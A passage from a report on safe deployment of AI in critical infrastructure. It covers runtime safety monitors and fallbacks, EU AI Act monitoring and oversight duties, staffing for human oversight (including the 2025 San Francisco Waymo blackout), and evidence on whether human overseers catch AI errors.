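Letting the system fall back to other estimators made its squared error 42% to 61% lower than always using the AI. But in a test with changing conditions, choosing the estimator by its error left 33% to 39% of data blocks unreadable, compared with 16% to 17% for a conventional estimator used throughout. Choosing by a measure designed around the receiver reduced this to 19% to 20%, still slightly worse than using no AI. Operators should therefore monitor the results they care about, such as breakdowns or lost data, as well as the model's statistical error.

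### Safe bounds and a trusted controller

Drift monitoring takes days or weeks, which is too slow for a model that controls equipment. Such a model needs limits that software enforces continuously. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that design, testing and verification cannot guarantee that such a system will encounter only what its developers anticipated, so it also needs protection while it runs.

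The best-known design for monitoring a model and falling back when it fails is the Simplex architecture, a form of runtime assurance. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers first proposed it for trying out complex new controllers on safety-critical systems.

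Suppose an AI controls the generator's load and the bearing must never exceed 110°C. In the worst case, the bearing's temperature rises by 6°C a minute. The monitor checks it every 10 seconds, so it could rise by 1°C between checks. After taking over, the trusted controller needs up to 50 seconds to stop the rise, which could add another 5°C. The monitor must therefore switch to the trusted controller at 104°C or below.

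A faster trusted controller lets the AI operate over a wider range. If the controller could stop the rise in 20 seconds, the limit could be 107°C. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note that Simplex generally restricts the AI to the region where engineers have certified that the trusted controller can recover. They propose calculating that region during operation and choosing between several trusted controllers. In their tests on path tracking for mobile robots, the design stayed safe when they introduced faults.

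Alternatively, a safety filter can adjust each unsafe command instead of replacing the AI. Jäger and colleagues note that filters can cause chattering, or rapid back-and-forth changes that may wear out equipment. A Simplex monitor could similarly switch back and forth if it returned control to the AI as soon as the bearing cooled to 103°C. The operator can avoid this by requiring, for example, that the bearing stay below 95°C for ten minutes and that a person approve the return.

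The monitor can respond only to what it measures. If the bearing thermometer reads 10°C too low, the monitor won't switch until the true temperature is 114°C. An AI could also wear out the machine gradually without crossing a limit. Simplex is of little use for a model that only predicts failures, because a missed warning doesn't itself push any measurement past a limit.

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI agents in power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing, and communication networks. It lists limited integration of runtime monitoring among the gaps that recur in all four fields.

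### Shutdown, manual control and thresholds for reverting

Below the trusted controller, the plant still needs the independent, non-AI trip described in the previous section, with its own sensor, power supply and connection to the equipment.

CISA advises operators to set thresholds for defaulting to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs no longer meet performance or safety requirements. It gives no figures, since these depend on the plant. For the generator, a set of rules might look like this:

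| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| Live readings fail their checks for an hour | Withhold predictions and notify the operator |
| A drift alert is unresolved after a week | Resume scheduled inspections alongside the model |
| The model misses two failures in six months | Stop using it until it passes a new validation |
| A bearing reaches 104°C under AI control | Switch to the trusted controller immediately |

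CISA also recommends that incident plans explain how to bypass or replace the AI, and that contracts let the operator disable AI features. The operator has no real fallback if turning off an AI feature means losing the rest of the control system.

Manual control is the last resort, and it works only if enough trained people are available and the manual valves and switches still function. Staff can lose skills they rarely use. Regular drills with the AI turned off would test the people and the equipment before an emergency.

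### Google's data-centre cooling

Google has used enforced bounds on a live system for years. In 2016, its AI recommended settings for data-centre cooling and operators applied them by hand, but the operators found this took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the next version, which controls the cooling directly.

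Every five minutes, the AI takes readings from thousands of sensors, predicts the effects of possible actions and discards any action it is not confident about. It then chooses the action expected to use the least energy within limits set by the operators. The data centre's local control system checks the instruction against its own limits before carrying it out. If the AI violates a safety constraint, control passes automatically to a neutral state in a way that avoids sudden changes. Operators can also switch from AI control to conventional rules at any time.

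Google deliberately kept the operating range narrow, giving up some possible savings. Energy efficiency was still 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% better nine months later. Gamble and Gao don't report how often the limits blocked an action or the system fell back, so their account shows that an AI kept within limits can save energy, but not how many failures the limits prevented. Uptime Institute also cautions in *AI cooling optimization* (2026) that reported savings from AI cooling are not always comparable and may be of little use in predicting what another site could save.

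Luo and colleagues later made a more careful comparison at two commercial sites. At each site, a similar AI and the conventional controller alternated daily for three months, and the researchers excluded the two hours after each handover. The AI used 9% less energy at a university and 13% less at a mixed-use building. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that these were two live experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. As a side benefit, the alternation kept the fallback controller in regular use.

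In the trial, software could guarantee that the AI respected 59 constraints on its actions, such as permitted settings, but not another 24 on future sensor readings, which the AI could only predict. The AI met those 24 most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller did. Some constraints proved too tight for either controller, and some combinations left the AI with no permitted action, so engineers had to revise them with the building managers.

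Both systems learned from live operation, and Luo's team retrained its model every day. Meta instead trained its cooling AI in a simulator, because a policy that learns online could breach service requirements or cause unsafe temperatures, according to its paper *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024).

### What Articles 72 and 73 of the AI Act require

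Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them under a documented plan. Providers must actively collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still complies with the Act. Where relevant, this includes how the system interacts with other AI systems. Much of the data will have to come from operators. The article does not prescribe a drift measure, an alert threshold or a schedule for revalidation.

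Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A provider must report once it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add details later.

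The provider must then investigate, and until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. An operator that restores an older model after an accident should therefore keep the failed version and its logs. If a provider of an Annex III system already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, this article requires it to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations.

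Once these duties apply to infrastructure, the word "irreversible" may limit what providers have to report. A blackout that engineers fix overnight might not qualify unless it also causes serious harm to people, property or the environment. The definition also leaves out near misses. If the generator's AI made a dangerous error and the independent trip stopped the machine in time, the provider would not have to report the error, although other operators of the same model would benefit from knowing about it.

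## How human oversight of an automated process is arranged

Software can enforce limits and switch to a fallback, but people still have to set those limits, handle the cases the software can't and notice when it is wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which assigned people monitor an AI system and intervene when necessary to reduce risk. They judge its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This definition excludes a technician who happens to glance at the generator's screen, as well as a supervisor who watches it all day but cannot stop the model.

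### Approval, supervision and review afterwards

The main choice is when a person gets involved. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action. With a human on the loop, the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The operator can also let the AI act and have someone review its decisions later.

| | Approval before action | Supervision | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
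| What the person sees | One proposed action and the evidence for it | The live state of the process, with alarms | Logs and outcomes, often for a sample of decisions |
| What the person can do | Approve, change or reject the action | Interrupt the AI, override it or take control | Correct what is still correctable, and retrain, restrict or withdraw the system |
| Time available | As long as the process can safely wait | From the first visible sign of trouble until harm occurs | Hours to weeks |
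| Suitable tasks | Restoring power after an outage | Steady running of a stable plant | Frequent decisions that do little harm or are easy to reverse |

Sharma and Pursiainen recommend that a person approve the restoring and reconfiguring of services, where a mistake could cause major harm. For example, switching a power line back on while a crew is still repairing it could kill someone, while customers can wait a few more minutes for a person to check. For predictive maintenance and steady operation, they recommend human supervision. Drawing on recent ISO work, they conclude that greater autonomy is acceptable only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time.

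An approval arrangement also needs a rule for what happens when nobody answers. Suppose the AI proposes reducing a generator's load because a bearing is hot, but the operator has left the room. If the AI waits for approval, the bearing may fail. If the proposal takes effect automatically after a minute, the operator is supervising the AI rather than approving its actions, and the organization should plan and staff for supervision.

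Reviewing decisions afterwards can't prevent the first bad one, but it can reveal patterns that single cases don't show. An operator who judges recommendations one at a time may not notice that the model does worse every winter. Gaube and colleagues therefore recommend at least three layers of oversight. People in the real-time layer correct individual outputs, engineers in the systemic layer study combined results and retrain or redesign the system, and compliance staff enforce regulations and contracts. One person can work in several layers, for example by rejecting a recommendation and also reporting that similar ones keep appearing.

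Sharma and Pursiainen describe another arrangement, human-in-command, in which people set the goals, safety limits and rules for escalation, and the AI works within them. They recommend it for crises. For example, someone accountable has to decide which parts of a city to supply when a utility can supply only half of it.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

A person can be assigned to oversee a system and still be unable to do so. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) summarise an argument by Sterz and colleagues that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions are met. The person needs enough knowledge to recognise and reduce risks (epistemic access) and the means to change the outcome (causal power). They also need to be in control of their own actions, and so not exhausted or drunk (self-control), and motivated to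 do the job properly (fitting intentions).

Gaube and colleagues apply their own framework to air traffic control, and the example illustrates all four conditions. It is a completed template, not a field study, so it can't show how often real control rooms meet the conditions. In the example, AI forecasts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, predicts each aircraft's path, warns of possible collisions and recommends course changes.

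The controllers get the knowledge they need by comparing the AI's predictions with radar, flight strips (short records of each flight) and reports from ground staff, and from training on the AI's known limitations. For example, a recommended course might resolve one conflict but create another, or the AI might lack information that the controller has. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between having the right information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. Faster radar data won't help a controller who overlooks an alert among dozens of others, or who sees a real alert and dismisses it as false.

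Controllers can change the outcome by directing pilots, modifying or ignoring a recommendation, or switching off a faulty function and returning to manual procedures. But they can't pause the process, since aircraft in flight have to keep moving. Many air traffic organisations therefore keep a basic backup system that can do just enough to land every aircraft safely.

Self-control depends partly on workload. Supervisors watch the load in each sector of airspace and can split a busy sector or merge quiet ones. Too little work can also be a problem, because people are poor at staying alert through long periods of passive monitoring.

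The controllers intend first to keep traffic safe and second to keep it moving. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight could still fail if responsibility is not clearly divided between controller and supervisor, since each might expect the other to handle a warning. Employers can also weaken motivation with productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, cites a news report that several contractors hired to grade the answers of OpenAI's models lost their jobs for having AI do the work.

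Meeting these conditions does not guarantee that a person will catch an error. A well-trained and motivated controller may follow a wrong recommendation because of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice despite contrary evidence.

### Oversight capacity as a queue

An operator can calculate in advance whether it has enough people. Suppose a control room receives 60 requests for approval an hour and each takes 30 seconds. That is 30 minutes of work, so the requests occupy half a person. The general formula is:

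people needed = (requests per hour × seconds per request) / 3,600

If a storm raises the number of requests to 1,200 an hour, the control room needs ten people. A team of four can answer only 480, so it falls behind by 720 requests every hour. After one hour, a new request will wait 90 minutes. If the storm then ends and requests return to 60 an hour, the team will need an hour and 43 minutes to clear the backlog.

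Requests come at irregular times, so delays occur even when there are enough people on average. If requests arrive at random and one person answers them in order, the average wait is 15 seconds when that person is busy half the time, but 135 seconds when they are busy 90% of the time. An operator that needs an answer within a minute therefore has to leave staff idle some of the time.

The team of four could avoid a queue during the storm by spending only 12 seconds on each request, but the checks might then be worthless. Faas and colleagues saw a similar problem in design workshops where four groups of three people oversaw an AI that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as concentrating on borderline cases or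 on the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops were small and concerned exams, so they don't show which approach would catch the most errors in a control room.

To manage the workload, operators can have staff approve similar requests from the automated process together, or answer the most dangerous ones first. They can also keep reserve staff on call or slow the process down. Operators need to prepare all of these measures before a disturbance. Staffing based on an ordinary week will be too low, because one storm can trigger hundreds of requests at once.

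### The San Francisco blackout of December 20, 2025

A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of intersections.

Waymo's cars drive themselves but can ask a remote human agent for help. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but occasionally request a confirmation check before proceeding. During one outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed responses added to congestion in some cases. Waymo eventually paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

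The Voice of San Francisco's report on a March 2026 city hearing describes Waymo's cars crossing dark intersections without much difficulty early in the blackout. By evening, the cars were encountering more dark intersections and sending more requests. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Some of these may have had other causes, such as ordinary gridlock.

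The surge in requests also affected the telephone line that emergency services use to reach the company. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, records that Waymo blamed the surge for both the slow answers on this line and the delays to its cars. Waymo told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

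Waymo (2026) later reported about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. These figures are from February 2026, not the night of the blackout. If each request took 30 seconds, as in the control-room example, two requests an hour from each of 43 cars would give an agent 43 minutes of work. Three requests an hour from each car would take more than 64 minutes, so one agent could not keep up. A ratio that works on a normal day could therefore become inadequate quickly if the same problem led many cars to request help at once.

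The cars stopped while they waited, which made the delays more harmful. Stopping may be cautious for one car on a quiet street, but many stopped cars can block a district. Stanford CIS, a technology-law centre, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets might have required freeing particular cars first. Answering requests in the order they arrived would not necessarily do that.

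Waymo's main remedy was to give the cars more information about regional power outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. The company had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment out of caution, and said they had worked in smaller outages. The change should shorten the queue, but if it does so by removing human checks, its safety depends on how often agents had corrected a car's plan, which Waymo's account does not include. If agents almost always agreed with the car, the checks added delay for little benefit.

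Waymo cars were also involved in gridlock during the 2026 Fourth of July celebrations, after which the mayor called for statewide standards for autonomous vehicles in emergencies and at major events (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). The cause may have been different, so the July gridlock doesn't show whether the December changes worked. Staffing remote assistance is a problem beyond Waymo, too. Senator Markey's office (2026) found significant differences between autonomous-vehicle companies in their remote operators' response times and qualifications.

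### Utah's staged prescribing pilot

Approving every decision takes a lot of staff time, so an operator may want to relax oversight as the AI builds up a good record. For example, in October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes patients' first prescriptions for acne. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The pilot lasts one year and covers only treatments applied to the skin (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

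If physicians find no errors among the first 100 patients, the rule of three lets them conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3%. After 500 patients without an error, the limit falls to 0.6%. Both limits cover only errors that a physician would recognise during the review, and a physician might not foresee that a treatment will irritate a patient's skin two weeks later.

A weekly sample is much better at finding common errors than rare ones. If 1% of prescriptions are wrong and the physician checks 20 a week (an invented number), a given week's sample has only an 18% chance of containing a wrong one.

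The similarity of the reviewed cases also matters. An earlier Utah pilot allows an AI system from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article by the law firm Dinsmore, instead describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. If there were ten classes with equal numbers of patients, a total of 250 cases would provide only 25 per class. Finding no errors in those 25 would still be consistent with an error rate of up to 11% in that class. With 250 cases per class, the limit would be 1.2%.

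An infrastructure operator could copy the stages but not the numbers, because a wrong switching command could black out a city, while a poor choice of acne cream affects one patient. The AI's first 100 commands might also all come on calm days, and their approval would be weak evidence of how it behaves in a storm. The operator should count approved cases separately for each dangerous condition and keep requiring approval in any condition with too few cases.

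An organization that relaxes human oversight should decide in advance which events would require stricter oversight again, such as a serious error or a model update.

### Control loops too fast for approval

Some systems make decisions too quickly for people to approve. If an AI adjusts a generator's controls ten times a second, it makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If each took 30 seconds to approve, the work would require 300 people, and even then every adjustment would be at least 30 seconds late. Sharma and Pursiainen give the example of balancing loads on a power grid within milliseconds to stop cascading failures. They accept full automation there, provided that the system's design and safeguards assure its safety.

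Supervision can also be too slow. In the earlier example of a bearing that must stay below 110°C, an automatic monitor had to switch to the trusted controller by 104°C. Suppose a person did this instead and needed 100 seconds to notice an alarm, understand it and respond. The bearing could warm by 10°C in that time, so the alarm would have to sound at 94°C. If the bearing often reached that temperature in normal running, the operator would get frequent false alarms.

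Time constraints like these are one reason CISA and its partners prefer a human in the loop for active control. Where AI does update the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state to determine when a person intervenes. For the generator, the operator might let the AI vary the output between 60 and 80 megawatts but require approval for anything outside that range. If two thermometers on the same bearing disagreed, the AI would have to hold the current setting until a person had checked. Starting the generator would also need approval, but an emergency shutdown should never wait for it.

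This arrangement lets people think about the limits in advance, when they have time, and then deal with a few exceptions. But the queue calculation still applies to those exceptions. A disturbance on the grid could push dozens of generators past their thresholds at once, so each machine needs a safe state it can hold while it waits.

When automation leaves operators fewer decisions, they get less practice, so manual drills become more important. CISA says one benefit of keeping operators in the loop is that they get training by taking part in decisions.

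### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the operator to carry out. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to:

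- understand the system's capabilities and limitations and monitor its operation
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system so that it comes to a safe stop

Another article requires organisations that deploy the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article applies to infrastructure yet.

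Sharma and Pursiainen note that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation. Where relevant, oversight measures can include built-in constraints that the system can't override. A fast grid controller might therefore comply without anyone approving its individual actions, as long as people could monitor it and stop it safely.

Critics doubt that people can do what the law expects. Gaube and colleagues cite research suggesting that oversight is sometimes not humanly possible. They also warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to prevent it, and that these people may then take the blame for failures by designers or employers. McClune complains that nobody explains how companies should provide the required oversight, how authorities will enforce it or "who exactly the person is".

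Article 14 does not require a person to catch every error, so part of this criticism asks too much of it. Gaube and colleagues themselves treat oversight as one layer of a larger safety system that can't address every risk. Their template shows that an organisation can specify who watches what and when to intervene. Where people can't act in time, the operator can restrict the AI or put an independent safeguard around it.

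The objection about enforcement is harder to answer. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that compliance criteria are difficult to put into practice and that standard evaluation methods may not be enough. An inspector can easily confirm that a stop button works, but not that a tired operator would press it in time. Article 14 also sets no response time, staffing level or detection rate. A utility with four trained overseers, a working stop button and complete documents might appear to comply, even if a storm would create enough work for ten overseers. To discover the shortage, the inspector would have to ask how many requests the utility expects during a storm and how long each takes to answer.

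## Whether human overseers catch AI errors

A utility can have enough trained overseers and still let wrong outputs through if the overseers don't notice the errors. Overseers can also add errors by rejecting correct outputs.

### The combined error rate

Suppose an AI is wrong at rate *e* and a person checks every output. The person misses a share *m* of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides a share *o* of its correct outputs. The error rate of the two together is:

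combined error rate = *e* × *m* + (1 − *e*) × *o*

Here are the results for 1,000 outputs from an AI that is wrong 2% of the time, with invented figures for the overseers:

| | No overseer | Misses 50%, wrongly overrides 2% | Misses 10%, wrongly overrides 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors that take effect | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Errors the overseer adds | 0 | 20 | 5 |
| Total errors | 20 | 30 | 7 |

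An overseer who catches half of the AI's errors can still raise the error rate from 2% to about 3% by needlessly overriding about 2% of the AI's correct outputs. Correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so even a low rate of needless overrides can add more errors than the overseer removes. Oversight lowers the error rate only if *o*, the share of correct outputs overridden, is less than *e* × (1 − *m*) / (1 − *e*), where *e* is the AI's error rate and *m* is the share of its errors that the overseer misses. In this example, the limit is about 1%.

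The formula weights all errors equally, but they are rarely equally bad. Suppose the 20 errors are all failing generators that the model classifies as healthy, each costing $2 million, while a needless override costs only a $2,000 inspection. Without an overseer, the errors cost $40 million. With the overseer who misses half of them, they cost $20 million plus about $39,000 in inspections, so oversight roughly halves the loss even though it increases the number of errors. If a needless override shut down a power station instead, the same overseer might do more harm than good.

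*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) concludes that any test of a person's ability to catch AI errors must also measure whether they leave correct output alone. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding goals for an overseer: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and getting better results with the AI than either would alone. The last is so demanding because, under the formula, it requires a low *m* and a very low *o*.

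Automation bias raises *m* in two ways. A technician may replace a healthy bearing because the model recommends it, despite normal temperature and vibration readings. Or the technician may overlook a failing bearing because the model gave no alarm. Most of the experiments below test only the first kind of mistake.

### Control-room experiments

Research in simulated control rooms has mostly tested whether AI helps operators when its advice is good. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), 47 people ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. Everyone had on-screen procedures for each alarm, and about half also had an AI panel that identified the cause of a problem and recommended what to do. Participants handled failures in pressure control, nitrogen supply and temperature control, the last of which set off a flood of alarms.

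Participants with the AI reacted faster, brought the plant back to normal sooner, had fewer alarms and reported a lower workload. But the consequences, such as plant shutdowns and overheated reactors, were nearly the same in both groups. The AI group scored lower on situational awareness, their understanding of what was happening in the plant. During critical alarms, they looked more at the AI's suggestions than at the procedures.

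The published version of the paper reports that the AI group performed better overall, but the preprint, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, reports that the group without AI did. The published result fits the rest of the data better, because the performance score depends on recovery time and the AI group recovered faster.

The experiment can't show whether operators catch AI errors, because the researchers treated the AI's recommended settings as optimal and counted any departure from them as the participant's error. The lower situational awareness is still concerning, because an operator who understands less about the plant has less basis for rejecting a bad recommendation. Participants rated their familiarity with control rooms at 2 out of 5 on average, so experienced operators might behave differently.

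Other simulations have had similar results and limits. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) also simulated a formaldehyde plant. In two of three scenarios, people with AI support performed better overall than people with only procedures and prioritised alarms. Abbas and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Hsieh and colleagues, in which 32 graduate students used a system that helped them identify the right procedure for abnormal conditions in a nuclear plant. The system reduced both errors and decision time by 25%. These results support giving operators good advice, but neither study measured *m*.

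### Meta-analyses of automation and AI

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation improved performance while the automation worked, but it reduced people's situational awareness and made them worse at coping when the automation failed. Both problems were greatest when automation went beyond analysing information and began selecting actions. For the generator, that boundary separates a model that displays the risk of failure from one that recommends replacing the bearing.

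Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments for *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combining the two tended to improve on the better one's performance when that was the person, and to fall short of it when that was the AI. Combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating something.

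This comparison undermines the assumption that adding a person to a good model always improves the result. It doesn't show that a more accurate AI needs no overseer, because it uses average accuracy on the cases in each experiment, while a plant may keep an overseer mainly for rare conditions that the model has never seen.

### Clinicians who received wrong advice

Medicine has the most direct evidence on *m* because researchers have deliberately given clinicians wrong advice. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

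Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even the most experienced group misrated more than half of the mammograms with incorrect suggestions.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used a working AI system that made its own mistakes. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, saw the system's answers and sources, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI helped them correct 110 wrong answers, but they changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

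The published figures from both studies are detailed enough to calculate the terms of the formula:

| Overseers | AI error rate (*e*) | AI errors missed (*m*) | Correct outputs overridden (*o*) | Combined error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 30% | 80% | 20% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 30% | 75% | 19% | 36% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 30% | 55% | 18% | 29% |
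| Physicians answering dermatology questions | 12.5% | 66% | 10% | 17% |

Only the very experienced radiologists had a lower error rate than the AI alone, and only by about one percentage point. At the rates in the table, inexperienced radiologists would make fewer errors than the AI only if it were wrong more than half the time. The dermatology result fits Vaccaro's pattern, since physicians with the AI made fewer errors than physicians alone (17% compared with 29%) but more than the AI alone (12.5%).

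In the dermatology study, the AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians missed 61 of these errors. In 44 of the 92, the physician's first answer was also wrong, and none of the 44 ended up right. In the other 48, the physician started with the correct answer and kept it 31 times. The remaining 17 were misses due to automation bias. Even a physician who never gave in to bad advice would therefore have caught only about half of the AI's errors. A control room operator would face the same limit if the operator and the model relied on the same misleading sensor.

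Studies of other clinicians found similar results. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings* describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses judged whether patients they were monitoring remotely would need urgent care. More accurate predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%. Inaccurate predictions made it worse, even when the data shown with them did not support the prediction. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice made participants significantly less accurate than they were without AI. The review also notes that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check.

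*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, found a smaller effect, with automation bias in only about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, though the study may have had too few cases to show a difference. However, time pressure did move participants' answers closer to the AI's wrong ones. Control room operators also face time pressure during a storm, when a growing queue leaves less time for each check.

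People can also trust an AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public. The cadets followed incorrect AI advice in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. In the formula, the cadets had a lower *m* than the public but not a lower *o*. Their training or experience may have made them less prone to automation bias, but it did not appear to make them more willing to accept good advice.

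### Why the rates may differ in service

Researchers need enough AI errors to study, so they usually make their systems less accurate than any a plant would buy. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on time-critical medical decisions, used simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. The researchers chose this level to produce enough wrong recommendations without making participants distrust the system.

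A crossover trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) had a more realistic error rate. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%. Pathologists were less accurate with the AI's help in 32 readings, including 12 where they adopted its wrong answer, though improvements were more common. They therefore failed to catch at least 10% of the AI's errors (12 of 120). The full share could be higher, because the 12 exclude readings that the pathologist would have gotten wrong anyway.

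It isn't clear whether people catch a larger or smaller share of errors when errors are rare. People may stop checking after seeing 500 good recommendations in a row, whereas a wrong one every few minutes gives them reason to stay alert. But an operator on the job faces real consequences and usually has more information than a volunteer with a short written case.

Evidence from ordinary work is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether doctors in a live trial had copied a language model's assessments. A classifier could not distinguish the clinical notes of doctors who used the chatbot from those of doctors who didn't. The paper takes this as compelling evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot directly. That is reassuring about copying, but the comparison doesn't measure how many of the chatbot's errors the doctors noticed. The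 notes would also look alike if the doctors had mostly ignored the chatbot.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden, whose full results appear in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026). Under standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. Under AI-supported screening, the AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest risk scores.

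In a trial of cancer screening in women, radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had also shown that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to ecancer's January 2026 report on the trial.

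These figures are much more relevant to practice than those from Dratsch's experiment, because the radiologists were screening real patients with a real product. They show that replacing part of a human check with AI can improve the results of the whole process, but not how often the radiologists caught the AI's mistakes. The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't separate the radiologists' contribution from the AI's. Screening missed 19.5% of cancers. The AI may have failed to flag some of these, and radiologists may have dismissed its warnings about others.

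The design may also have contributed to the result by directing extra human attention to the riskiest cases instead of requiring the same check for every case. An operator could do this with generators by having a second engineer review only the machines with the highest risk scores. But a failing machine with a low score would then get less attention than before, so the operator would need to know how often the model gives low scores to machines that later fail.

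### What happens after months of use

Most experiments last an hour or two, while an operator may work with the same model for years. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that help people make decisions. Only 51 (18.6%) dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using the algorithm. More than half of the trials were in medicine.

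Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that a trial should measure separately. Suppose operators who have never used AI catch 80% of developing faults. Operators who use it for the first time catch 90%, those who have used it for a year catch 85%, and those who lose it after a year catch 70%. (All of these figures are invented.)

| Effect | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use against never having used it | +10 points |
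| Habituation | A year of use against first use | −5 points |
| Global | A year of use against never having used it | +5 points |
| Skilling | AI removed after a year against never having used it | −10 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A one-day trial would measure only the immediate gain of 10 points and overstate the long-term benefit. It would also miss the skilling effect, which determines how well the plant runs when the AI is off.

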